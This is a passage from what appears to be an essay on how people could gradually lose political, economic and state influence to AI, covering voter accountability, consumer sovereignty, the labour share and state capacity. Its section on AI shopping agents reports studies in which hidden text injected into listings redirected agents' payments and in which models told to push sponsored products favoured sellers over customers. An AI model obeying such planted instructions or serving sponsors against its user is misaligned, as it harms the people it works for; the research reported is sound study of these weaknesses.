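| The poor | 80% | 60% | 35% |

Among proposals that the rich like more, an extra 20 percentage points of support from the poor goes with a success rate 10 points higher. The same is true among proposals that the poor like more. But across the whole table, the average success rate is 35 per cent whether 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the poor are in favour, so the poor seem to have no influence.

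The same numbers also fit a rule under which only the preferences of the rich count, which weakens Enns's argument. Under this rule, the success rate is 25 per cent when 40 per cent of the rich are in favour, 35 per cent when 60 per cent are and 45 per cent when 80 per cent are. Policy can therefore seem to follow the wishes of the poor within each group of proposals even if politicians ignore the poor.

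In the real data, Enns found that among proposals with the same level of affluent support, those the poor liked less were *more* likely to become law. Equal influence would predict the opposite. Gelman thought this was close to the usual view that the affluent have more say. Enns replied that politicians don't know enough about the gaps between groups to act on them, so something else must be responsible. Perhaps the changes that poorer people favour, such as new spending programmes, are harder to get through Congress. Enns has probably shown that the evidence for zero influence is weak, but not that influence is equal. Also, "affluent" in these data means the richest fifth or tenth of Americans, not billionaires, who may have far more influence.

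European studies have mostly found a similar tilt toward the rich. *Not Just Money* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2021) found that German policy followed the wishes of higher social classes more closely, and *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* (Schakel, 2021) reached a similar conclusion. Private campaign money plays a much smaller part in both countries than in the United States, so it can't be the whole explanation. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compared dozens of countries and found a small advantage for the rich. Some research on taxes and public spending, however, finds that middle-class influence over these policies has stayed remarkably stable in rich democracies, even though market incomes have become more unequal.

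Most of this work shows that influence is unequal but doesn't show that ordinary people are losing it. Influence can also recover quickly. *Affluence and Influence* (Gilens, 2012) found that American policy followed the wishes of less affluent people more closely when a presidential election was near or the parties were evenly matched. The accountability model would predict this, because politicians have more to gain from pleasing voters at those times.

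### Do voters punish the right people?

Even politicians who pay attention to voters have little reason to govern well if voters are poor judges of their performance. Achen and Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often are. They estimate that Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in November 1916 because sharks had killed four people off the coast that July. They also calculate that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. Voters judge the economy mostly by the last few months before the election. Achen and Bartels think that most people vote according to their social identity and adjust their opinions to match.

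Mistakes like these reduce *d*. Suppose that good behaviour would raise the chance of re-election by 30 points if voters judged only performance, but that weather, sharks and party loyalty settle half of all elections. The real difference is then 15 points. If the office is worth 50, the office-holder will take a gain of 10, because good behaviour adds only 7.5 in expected value.

The shark result has not held up well. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Fowler and Hall examined every recorded fatal shark attack in American history and found little sign that attacks affect elections in general. The New Jersey result depended on choices such as which counties to include.

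Punishing politicians for bad luck can also make sense. In Ferejohn's model, voters accept no excuses because they can't tell bad luck from laziness, which gives office-holders a reason to try harder. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make It Rain?*, found that American voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather, but respond much more strongly to how those politicians handle the damage. For example, presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid lost votes.

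Other evidence supports Achen and Bartels. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation saved about fifteen dollars in later damage. Voters therefore seem to have real but crude control. They can punish a government for a visible failure, but do much less to make it prevent harms that have not yet happened. A slow loss of human influence to AI could easily be a harm of this kind.

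### Parties without members

To replace a bad government, voters also need an alternative. The political scientist Peter Mair argued in *Ruling the Void* (2013) that European parties had moved away from society and into the state, as citizens retreated from politics into private life. In a group of long-established democracies, party membership fell from almost 10 per cent of the electorate in 1980 to under 5 per cent in the late 2000s. In Britain, it fell from about 1.7 million people to about half a million over the same period.

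Parties could manage with fewer members because state subsidies and television had made members' subscriptions and door-knocking less important. A party that lives on public money is somewhat like a rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it can fund itself without taxing them heavily.

In the accountability model, a party's loss of members need not weaken voters' control. Ferejohn assumed that challengers were as selfish as the people in office, and voters could still control both by threatening to replace one with the other. Mair's other main point is more worrying, because it concerns decisions that governments had moved to institutions voters cannot remove, such as central banks and parts of the European Union. Dismissing a minister is a poor way to influence a decision the minister no longer makes.

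The decline that Mair described was gradual and has lasted for decades, but parts of it have reversed. The British Labour Party's membership nearly tripled between 2014 and 2017, though the party later lost much of that gain. Voters can also still destroy a party that disappoints them. The French Socialists won 29 per cent of the first-round vote in the 2012 parliamentary election and 7 per cent five years later. New parties have replaced many of the old ones, often without building a large membership. It seems easier to restore competition between parties than to rebuild the local branches that once connected them to ordinary people.

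### When officials rely on AI

Some politicians already use AI for advice. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI services for a second opinion. A month later Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system named Diella as "minister" for public procurement and promised that government contracts would be free of corruption.

Taking advice from AI need not weaken ministers' accountability. If voters judge only results, they don't have to know whether a minister listened to a civil servant, a consultant or a chatbot. Voters' control weakens if they excuse a minister because an AI system gave bad advice, or if they can no longer tell whether the government has done well.

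The earlier example can include both problems. Suppose that an office-holder has a 70 per cent chance of re-election if voters think the record is good and a 30 per cent chance if they think it is bad. Let *q* be the chance that voters judge the record correctly, and *b* the chance that they blame a bad record on the AI and treat the office-holder as if it were good. The expected loss from misbehaving is then

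50 × 0.4 × (2*q* − 1) × (1 − *b*).

| Voters judge correctly (*q*) | Voters blame the AI (*b*) | Expected loss | Enough to outweigh a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | 14 | Yes |
| 70% | 0% | 8 | No |
| 85% | 40% | 8.4 | No |
| 95% | 40% | 10.8 | Yes |

If voters only guess, *q* is 50 per cent and the office-holder loses nothing by misbehaving, however many people vote. Better information can make up for some blame-shifting, as the last row shows, but not if voters always blame the AI. If control over AI contracts raised the gain from misbehaving from 10 to 30, even perfectly informed voters could not prevent it in this example.

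Direct evidence on whom voters blame for decisions made with AI is scarce, but politicians have tried to shift blame to simpler systems. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set school exam grades in England after the pandemic stopped exams. Students protested, and the government abandoned the results within days. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of the exam regulator and the top civil servant in the education department both left within weeks, while the education secretary kept his job for another year. The protests probably worked because every student could see their result and compare it with what their teachers had predicted, but many decisions that officials make with AI will be harder to check.

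AI could also help voters check what politicians do. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people used AI models to look into political questions. They became better at telling true information from false, but people who used an ordinary internet search improved by about the same amount, so the main advantage of AI may be that it saves time. Page also describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament, which meant checking thousands of receipts that few citizens would have read themselves.

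Better information doesn't always change votes. Brazilian voters punished mayors when official audits revealed corruption, especially where local radio could spread the news. But Dunning and colleagues combined trials from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019), and found that telling people about their politicians' performance had no effect on average. AI can also mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues studied almost 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), and found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

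Citizens might rely less on politicians if AI made it easier to vote on laws directly. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI could draft proposals and help campaigners collect signatures, which would let citizens force referendums more cheaply and more often. Altman also warns that fake content and personalised persuasion could leave less room for real debate. Frequent referendums might tire voters too, as frequent elections seem to have done.

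How people use AI to judge a government may matter as much as how accurate the AI is. An assistant that explained what a budget would do for each voter's household could make everyone better informed. But it could also encourage people to vote according to what their own household gets, which in Ferejohn's model lets the office-holder play them off against one another. A public audit might do more to hold a government accountable than millions of private answers, even accurate ones.

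## Do consumers steer the economy, and can they lose that influence?

Apart from voting, most people exert explicit influence mainly through what they buy. They shop far more often than they vote, and a business that ignores them can lose sales the same day. But unlike votes, this influence grows with spending, so a person who spends ten times as much as a neighbour has ten times the influence on what companies make. Because most people's spending money comes from work, consumers could lose influence if AI took over their jobs, even if they remained free to buy whatever they could afford.

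### Do people choose what they want?

The economist William Harold Hutt popularised the term "consumers' sovereignty" in 1936. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* reports that Hutt thought consumers were sovereign as long as they kept their "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)" and did not hand it to a government that would decide for them. Persky's *Retrospectives* (1993) notes that Hutt said little about efficiency and was mainly interested in who holds power in a free society. The American economist Frank Fetter had already compared spending to voting in 1905, when he wrote that every penny spent in a market gives a right to vote.

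Hutt thought everyone's preferences should count equally, but knew that the rich have more money to back theirs. He answered that many goods get cheaper to make in large numbers, so companies can profit by serving millions of poor customers. That is true of clothes and phones but not of land, which nobody can mass-produce. Decades later, to limit the effect of giving Black citizens the vote in South Africa, Hutt proposed weighting votes by income or taxes paid, which would have made elections work more like markets.

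People's wants may also not be their own. Galbraith's *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), imagines a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the demons came uninvited, it would make sense to find him some shirts, but if he had raised them himself and each purchase stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith thought that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, largely through advertising. In a passage quoted in Lipton's *The Mythology of Affluence*, he insisted that a person's urgent wants "must be original with himself". If he was right, some of consumers' apparent influence belongs to advertisers.

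Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied to Galbraith that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from food, shelter and sex. A taste for Jane Austen is real even though nobody felt a need for novels before they existed. Hayek also denied that any producer can decide what people will want, because rival producers are trying to persuade the same people, who are also influenced by one another's example. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could determine consumers' wants.

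The evidence mostly supports Hayek about individual producers. Ford advertised its Edsel car heavily in 1957 and dropped it two years later. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied television advertising for 288 American brands and found that doubling it typically raised a brand's sales by only about 1 per cent. But Galbraith could still be right that advertising as a whole makes people want more goods and less free time. That claim is much harder to test.

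Hayek's argument relies on consumers having many competing influences. It would be weaker if most people and their friends took advice from the same AI system.

### How much do workers earn and consumers spend?

Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show that people drive the American economy. Consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent of GDP, and the labour share has stayed at around 60 per cent "for over a century".

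The spending figure is about right for today but was closer to 60 per cent in 1970. It also includes medical treatment that government programmes pay for, and an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes. A bigger problem is that consumer spending grew as a share of GDP while the labour share was falling, so a high figure doesn't show that workers do most of the spending.

The claim about the labour share is out of date. The Penn World Table, the database that Kulveit and colleagues cite, only goes back to 1950. The share was fairly stable for half a century, at about 65 per cent of output in the early 1950s, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, and 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It then fell by 11 percentage points in 26 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8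 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

Another official measure is at a similar low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter. Employees will probably receive less than half of national income this year, for the first time since records began in 1929. The figure is lower partly because it leaves out self-employed people's earnings from work.

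Economists disagree about how widespread the decline in labor's share of income is. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) found that the share had fallen since about 1980 in 42 of the 59 countries with enough data. It attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper machines and computers, which encouraged companies to replace workers. But Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) found little decline in most rich countries outside the United States once they excluded housing and self-employment, which countries record in different ways.

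Even the American decline in labor's share of income is partly a matter of definition. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) attribute the long-run fall to the way statisticians now count software and research as investments, whose returns go to their owners. The decline can still reflect a real change. If companies earn more from software and similar assets, such as AI systems, and less from people's work, the owners of those assets have more money to spend.

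AI can't have caused most of the fall in the labour share since 2000. The share averaged 55.6 per cent this decade up to late 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and that average already reflects about three quarters of the fall. Gulf Daily News lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. AI may be contributing now. In the year to mid-2026, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent, while hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation.

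Spending has probably become more concentrated too. Moody's Analytics, a research company, estimated in early 2025 that the top tenth of American earners did about half of all consumer spending, up from 36 per cent three decades earlier. It inferred this from households' income and wealth, whereas in the government's survey of what households buy, the entire top fifth accounts for only about 39 per cent of spending. Surveys tend to miss some spending by the very rich, so the truth is probably in between. If Moody's is right, the other nine tenths already have only about half the influence that comes from spending.

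### Richer, but with less influence

A simple example shows how people could get richer and still lose influence. Suppose that the lower 90 per cent of earners receive 70 per cent of all wages and 30 per cent of all capital income, such as profits, rent and interest. If *L* is the labour share, their share of total income is

0.7*L* + 0.3(1 − *L*) = 0.3 + 0.4*L*.

Each ten-point fall in the labour share therefore cuts their share of total income by four percentage points. The table shows what happens if AI cuts the labour share from 60 to 20 per cent and triples output.

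| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 20% |
| Lower 90%: share of income | 54% | 38% |
| Lower 90%: total income | 54 | 114 |
| Top 10%: total income | 46 | 186 |
| Average income in the top 10%, as a multiple of the rest | 7.7 | 14.7 |

The lower 90 per cent have about twice as much money as before but less influence over what the economy produces, which is relative disempowerment. Output would have to grow by only 42 per cent to leave them no worse off in absolute terms.

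Their share of consumer spending would be higher than their share of income, because rich people save more. If the lower 90 per cent spent all their income and the top tenth spent 60 per cent of theirs, the lower group's share of spending would fall from 66 to 51 per cent. But savings also influence the economy, since they pay for new factories and data centres. In this example, the top tenth would have four times as much to invest.

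Even people whose income had doubled could end up with less of the things that are in fixed supply, such as land. If everyone spent the same fraction of their income on land, the share going to the lower 90 per cent would fall from 54 to 38 per cent, or about 30 per cent less land for each person. They could buy twice as many phones but would have smaller homes or live further from the most popular places.

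The results depend on how much capital ordinary people own. The top tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of the shares and investment funds outside workplace pensions. If the bottom 90 per cent received 12 per cent of capital income instead of 30, their share of total income would fall from 47 to 24 per cent as output tripled, so their income would rise by only about half.

Something similar happened in China, though for different reasons. Household consumption fell from about 47 per cent of national product in 2000 to about 35 per cent in 2010, while companies and local governments invested heavily in factories, railways and housing. Chinese people could still buy roughly twice as much in 2010 as in 2000. Consumption's share then recovered to about 40 per cent within about ten years, so part of the loss was reversible. It has never returned to its 2000 level, although the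 government has said for two decades that it wants people to spend more.

### Could shares and taxes replace wages?

A dollar from dividends or a government payment buys as much as a dollar from work. People could therefore keep their influence as consumers without wages if they owned enough of the economy or received enough of the tax revenue from it.

In the example, the lower 90 per cent would need 50 per cent of capital income instead of 30 to regain their old share of total income. A tax could restore that share without changing who owns the capital. If the government took a third of all capital income and paid it out equally to everyone, the lower 90 per cent would again have 54 per cent of total income. That is a large tax, especially on top of existing ones, but it is conceivable for a country whose output has tripled.

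Much of the growth may happen where ordinary savers can't invest. That would make it harder for them to keep up by buying index funds, which hold shares in hundreds of companies, or by letting AI invest for them, as some people think they could. American law keeps most people who earn less than $200,000 a year from buying shares in private companies, unless they are already wealthy. OpenAI and Anthropic each became worth hundreds of billions of dollars while they were still private. Index funds gave savers only a small, indirect stake in them, through companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that had invested early.

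These rules favour rich people over poor people, but they give an AI system no obvious advantage over a human investor with equally good AI advice. The index-fund argument is therefore a better answer to the fear that AI systems will end up with all the money than to the fear that a few people will. Index funds don't help people who have no savings to invest when their wages disappear.

Income from property or state payments also depends more on politics than wages do. People who lose their savings will probably manage if they can still work, but they may not if they lived entirely on dividends. People who live on state payments can't strike.

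Alaska shows that even a democracy can cut payments to its residents. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and for decades a formula set the amount. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,100 to $1,022. A year later, the state's supreme court ruled that politicians could decide the amount each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, although the fund had grown a great deal.

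But Alaskans still receive a dividend, and it has been a major issue in state elections since the governor cut it. He became unpopular and dropped out of the 2018 race. So payments like these can protect consumers' influence as long as voters can defend the payments.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI systems might come to control a growing share of resources and make more economic decisions themselves. Much of the economy could then consist of computing for purposes that have nothing to do with people. Today, companies buy machines and raw materials mostly to produce something that a person or government will eventually pay for. If AI-run companies mainly supplied one another and reinvested what they earned, consumers could keep their incomes and still have less influence on the economy. Consumer spending would then fall as a share of GDP, so that share is worth tracking, although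 it shows little about who does the spending.

### When AI does the shopping

People could also keep their money but stop deciding how to spend it, because AI agents can now search for products, compare them and pay. In 1938 the economist Frederic Benham dismissed worries about advertising by saying that a monarch whose slaves advise and cajole him is still a monarch. Advertising leaves the decision to the consumer, whereas an AI agent can decide and buy on the consumer's behalf.

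In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop and asked AI models to shop there. They randomly varied the products' position, price, rating and labels to measure how much each affected the agents' choices. The agents preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as people do. But they also favoured products in the top row of the page, and different models favoured different columns. They avoided products marked as sponsored and were more likely to choose those the shop had endorsed.

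Sellers could exploit this. When the researchers had another AI system make small changes to a product's description, the product sometimes gained substantial market share. Human shoppers also have biases, but these differ from person to person. If half of all shoppers used the same agent, a trick that worked on it would win half the market at once.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, found a different weakness in a simulated economy where AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and builders. The customers' agents tended to accept the first reasonable offer, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. In a market like that, businesses would invest in speed even though hardly any customers had asked for it.

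The Microsoft team also let some businesses cheat, for example by using fake awards or hidden text that told the customer's agent to choose them. None of these tricks worked on one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, but with GPT-4o, hidden instructions diverted all the payments to the cheating businesses. Both models are now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably harder to fool, though sellers' methods will improve too.

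A more capable AI agent will not help consumers if it works for someone else. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told AI models to promote sponsored products while advising customers. Most models put the company's interests ahead of the customer's in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 per cent of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. This is closer to what Galbraith feared than any television advert, because one company could influence what people want, tell them what is available and place the order.

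People may not notice when their agent serves them badly. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, which led to 186 deals. In some versions of the experiment, part of the group had a weaker model without knowing it. The stronger model got better prices, but people with the weaker one were about as satisfied. If rich people could afford better agents, poor people would lose influence both because they have less money and because their agents would get less for it. The participants were a small group of colleagues trading things like used bicycles, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

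AI agents could also make consumers more powerful. Page argues that cheap expert knowledge could shift power from companies to customers, provided that competition and transparency keep AI companies from slanting the advice. The charity Citizens Advice estimated in 2018 that British customers who stayed loyal to their bank, insurer, or phone or broadband company overpaid by about £4 billion a year. An agent that checked prices every month and switched providers automatically could save them much of that, and companies would have less reason to exploit loyal customers.

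Whether agents strengthen or weaken consumers probably depends most on who pays for the agents and how easily people can switch between them. A shopper who pays for an agent and can replace it tomorrow still has the kind of choice that Hayek thought mattered. Someone whose agent comes free with a phone, earns commission from sellers and holds ten years of personal records has much less of that choice. That would be a form of lock-in, though a law that let people take their records to another agent would make it easier to leave.

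### Have consumers ever lost their influence and got it back?

Consumers have lost influence to governments, cartels and monopolies, and have often regained it. The time this took varied widely.

Britain rationed food from 1940. Hutt, who usually opposed planning, accepted planning in wartime because he assumed consumers wanted victory above all. But rationing continued for nine years after the war, and bread, which was not rationed during the war, was rationed from 1946 to 1948. The Conservatives promised to end controls, won the 1951 election and ended the last rationing in 1954. In this case, people used their votes to recover their influence as shoppers.

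Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining by around 1880. Congress passed a law against monopolies in 1890, under pressure from farmers and small businesses, and the Supreme Court broke the company up in 1911. By then, new competitors had already reduced its share to under two thirds. Markets can therefore undo a monopoly without government action, but in this case the decline took decades and depended mainly on the discovery of new oil fields that Standard Oil did not control.

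German consumers waited longer for protection from cartels. The country's highest court ruled in 1897 that companies could enforce price-fixing agreements, and by the mid-1920s Germany had about 2,500 cartels. Elected governments did little about them, and the Nazis made some of them compulsory. The Allied occupation authorities banned cartels in 1947, and West Germany passed its own competition law in 1957 despite strong opposition from industry. The vote was evidently not enough to protect consumers, since Germans had free elections throughout the 1920s.

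Central planning removed much more of consumers' influence than any cartel. Soviet planners decided what to produce from 1928 until the system collapsed in 1991, and shoppers queued for whatever was available. In Poland, people without meaningful votes could still resist as workers. The government raised food prices in December 1970 and reversed the increase two months later, after a wave of strikes, the last by textile workers in Łódź. It tried again in 1976 and gave in within a day. Another increase in 1980 set off the strikes that created the trade union Solidarity, which won partly free elections in 1989. The new government freed most prices in January 1990.

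The Polish case is probably the most worrying for a future with AI. Polish workers regained their influence as consumers because the state needed them to build ships and weave cloth. If machines had done this work, the workers would have had much less to bargain with.

These examples don't show how often consumers regain lost influence, because they leave out cases where the loss has lasted. Cuba, for example, introduced its ration book in 1962 and still uses it.

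Consumers have had less success when they relied on their spending alone. A boycott can hurt a company when its customers can easily switch to a competitor, as Bud Light's could. The brand lost about a quarter of its American sales in 2023, and its place as the country's best-selling beer, after conservatives objected to a promotion with a transgender influencer. But customers of a monopoly have no competitor to switch to, and people who have lost their income have little spending to withdraw.

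The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, shows the strength and limits of consumer pressure. In December 1955, Black residents, most of whom could not vote, stopped using the city's segregated buses. They had made up about three quarters of the passengers, and the bus company lost most of its income. By the following April the company was willing to end segregation because it needed their fares. The city's leaders, who did not need Black residents' votes, went to court to stop it. The boycott ended after 381 days, when the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated buses took effect.

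## Can a state lose its capacity gradually, and can it rebuild it?

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes collecting taxes, paying teachers and enforcing the law outside the capital. When it decays, citizens lose influence even if every vote still counts, because the government they control can do less for them. But a capable state can also use its records, officials and police against its citizens, and automation may give states more of this capacity than they have ever had.

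### Power over society and power through it

Sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is what rulers can do without regularly negotiating with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural power* is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. A Roman emperor could have almost anyone killed but had trouble controlling people who lived far away. A modern democratic government can't kill its opponents, but it can deduct income tax from millions of workers' pay before they receive it, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850.

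| | Short reach into society | Long reach into society |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers must negotiate | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (today's democracies) |
| Rulers need not negotiate | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (Soviet Union) |

Over the long run, infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has risen and fallen without any trend. This is mildly reassuring because it means that societies have escaped despotic rule many times. For most of history, though, the despots they escaped had little infrastructural power.

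Mann also pointed out that the techniques that extended states' reach, such as writing, coinage and faster transport, were never used only by states. They made whole societies better at organising, so they didn't necessarily shift power towards the state. AI could follow the same pattern if citizens can get systems about as good as the government's.

Most researchers now use "state capacity" to mean infrastructural power. Its simplest measure is tax revenue as a share of national product. According to Akitoby's *Improving Tax Collection, Raising Tax Revenue and Lessons in Tax Reform* (2018), this is 15 per cent in a typical developing country and 40 per cent in a typical advanced economy. But a low share doesn't always mean low capacity, since a country may tax lightly because its voters prefer it or because it has oil.

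Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, combine 21 indicators of how well a state can raise revenue, keep order and administer its policies. They assume that capacity, which can't be observed directly, affects every indicator, and they estimate the level that best fits all of them. The estimates cover 177 countries from 1960 to 2015, so they can't yet show any effect of AI.

Measures like this often infer capacity partly from results, such as high vaccination rates or low crime. Brambor et al. object in *The Lay of the Land* that these results can have other causes. For gradual disempowerment, a bigger limitation is that Hanson and Sigman deliberately leave out despotic power. This is reasonable, because they want to study capacity separately from democracy, but it means that a government could automate its ministries, stop listening to its citizens and score higher than before.

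### Why governments neglect capacity

Besley and Persson, in *The Origins of State Capacity*, treat capacity as an investment. A tax office or a land register costs money now and pays off later, when somebody else may be in power. In their model, two groups compete for office, and tax revenue can pay for something both want, such as defence, or for handouts that go mainly to the group in power. Rulers who expect to lose office therefore have a reason to leave their successors a weak tax system.

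Here is a simplified version. Suppose that a better tax office would let the next government raise an extra 100, half from each of two equally large groups. In a war, the money pays for defence that is worth twice its cost and benefits both groups equally. In peacetime, the group in power hands the money out and keeps 80 of it. If *w* is the chance of war and *s* is the chance that the present rulers stay in power, their group can expect to gain

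100*w* + (1 − *w*)(80*s* + 20(1 − *s*)) − 50.

| Chance of war | Chance of staying in power | How the groups share handouts | Rulers' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80 to 20 | 27 |
| 10% | 30% | 80 to 20 | −6 |
| 50% | 30% | 80 to 20 | 19 |
| 10% | 30% | 50 to 50 | 5 |

In the second row, the rulers wouldn't improve the tax office even if it cost nothing, because their rivals would probably use it against them. They would improve it if the threat of war grew, or if a constitution made both sides share handouts equally, so that it no longer mattered who won.

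The first version of the model has only two periods and no decay. In *Weak States and Steady States*, Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2013) assume that capacity wears out unless governments maintain it. If a state that can tax 30 per cent of income loses a twentieth of its capacity every year, it can tax about 23 per cent after five years, 18 after ten and 11 after twenty, though it never loses more than 1.5 percentage points in a single year.

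Rebuilding is slow if doing it quickly costs more. Besley and Persson assume that doubling the amount of capacity built at once more than doubles the cost, which makes sense when the number of people who can train tax inspectors is limited. If the cost in units is the square of the percentage points added in a year, restoring the 12 points lost over ten years would cost 144 units if done in one year, but 12 units if spread evenly over twelve.

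A state can stay weak for as long as its politics are unstable and winners take nearly everything. But once governments become more secure, or have to share more fairly, they have a reason to rebuild its capacity. This makes the weakness different from the trap in Battu's model of lost skills.

History offers some support. Britain introduced an income tax in 1798 to pay for war with France, and the United States introduced its first in 1861, during the Civil War. Besley and Persson also found patterns across countries that fit the theory, though they call these results preliminary. But states that fought wars and failed to build an army or a tax system often disappeared, as Poland did in 1795, so the surviving states make war look better for capacity than it was.

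### How long do the effects last?

The effects of a state can last long after the state is gone. In 1698 the Vietnamese state of Dai Viet organised the land east of a line through southern Vietnam into administrative villages. The land to the west had belonged to the Khmer (Cambodian) empire and got such villages only in the early nineteenth century, a few decades before the French arrived. *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam* (Dell, Lane and Querubin, 2018) compares places near the line, where other conditions were similar. Households on the eastern side now consume about a third more, and people there have almost an extra year of schooling.

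The French abolished the institutions of Dai Viet, the state that drew the line, and three different central governments have since ruled both sides. But the habit of cooperating seems to have survived. Dai Viet set each village a quota of taxes and soldiers but couldn't manage thousands of villages itself, so it left the details to councils that the village men elected. Between 1969 and 1973, people on the eastern side were still nearly twice as likely to take part in local civic organisations.

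This is evidence that people's ability to organise can outlast the state that encouraged it. It also suggests how they could lose that ability. Dai Viet needed villagers to run local affairs because it could not do so from the capital. A government that could use AI to assess every household directly would not need their help, and villagers might never learn to cooperate, or might slowly forget how.

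### Rebuilding in Georgia and Liberia

Georgia's state collapsed along with the Soviet Union. In the early 1990s government revenue was about 7 per cent of national product, according to the World Bank's *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, and it still averaged only about 15 per cent between 1998 and 2003. The police worked much like a criminal gang. Officers earned as little as $44 a month, took bribes and passed part of the money up to their bosses.

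After mass protests brought down Georgia's president in November 2003, Mikheil Saakashvili won the next election with 96 per cent of the vote. His government dismissed around 16,000 police officers. Kakachia and O'Shea, in *Why does police reform appear to have been more successful in Georgia*, report that the government kept only 15 per cent of the patrol police and raised pay roughly tenfold. It paid wages into bank accounts, so officers no longer depended on their superiors for cash, and made drivers pay fines at a bank instead of at the roadside. By 2010 over 70 per cent of Georgians trusted the police, compared with about 30 per cent of Russians.

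Tax revenue recovered just as quickly, from 10.9 per cent of national product in 2003 to 24.2 per cent in 2008 (USAID, 2023), while the government cut tax rates. Revenue from value-added tax rose from 8.5 to about 11.5 per cent of national product between 2005 and 2009, according to the IMF's *Lessons for tax reform* (2018), even though the rate had fallen.

So a state can regain in five years a capacity it had lacked for more than a decade. That is much faster than the theory would suggest if rebuilding quickly takes so many resources, perhaps because Georgia replaced its officials instead of retraining them. The theory better explains why the reform happened there. Saakashvili's government was secure and united, while in Kyrgyzstan, which had inherited the same kind of police, rival factions fought over the state and nobody reformed it. Russia is harder for the theory to explain, because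 its government was secure and fairly capable but had little interest in cleaning up the police.

Georgians gained a working state but little control over it. Courts hardly ever acquitted anyone, and prisons were overcrowded and brutal. The World Bank (2012) praised the reforms but noted that Georgia still had to build a robust system of checks and balances. In October 2012 voters removed Saakashvili's party, weeks after videos showed guards torturing prisoners. The party that replaced it has since used the police to break up protests against its rule.

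Liberia started from an even lower point. Its civil wars ended in 2003 after fourteen years, and its government's yearly budget was only about $80 million in 2006. By 2011 the budget had passed $500 million, and Akitoby counts Liberia among five successful tax reformers of the period. The country had a great deal of help from foreign experts, who had to countersign spending in key ministries, and from thousands of UN peacekeepers, who provided most of the security. Other kinds of capacity recovered more slowly. When Ebola arrived in 2014, Liberia had only about 50 doctors for over four million people, and the disease killed about 4,800 people there.

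### Cutting the US civil service

Rich countries can lose capacity quickly too. In 2025 the Trump administration set out to shrink the US federal government, at first through a cost-cutting unit led by Elon Musk. About 317,000 people left the civil service that year and 68,000 joined, which reduced a workforce of about 2.4 million by roughly a tenth. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, shrank from about 102,000 employees to 76,000 in a few months.

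The IRS fits Besley and Persson's theory well, because each party could expect the other to be in charge of whatever it built. In 2022, a Democratic Congress gave the agency an extra $80 billion over ten years. Republicans won the House later that year, and over the next two and a half years Congress took back about half of the money.

Some of the lost capacity returned quickly. The agency that looks after nuclear weapons dismissed over 300 people in February 2025 and reinstated nearly all of them within days. The National Weather Service lost more than 500 staff and got permission that summer to hire 450. In November, the law that ended a long government shutdown cancelled about 4,000 layoffs the administration had begun during the shutdown. In December, nine months after closing a team that did similar work, the administration announced a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year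 terms.

These reversals came mostly where the damage was obvious and the staff were still available. By contrast, the employees and local partners of USAID, the foreign aid agency, scattered after it closed in July 2025. A government can recruit hundreds of weather forecasters in a year, but it can't quickly replace those with twenty years' experience.

### When the state gets stronger and society doesn't

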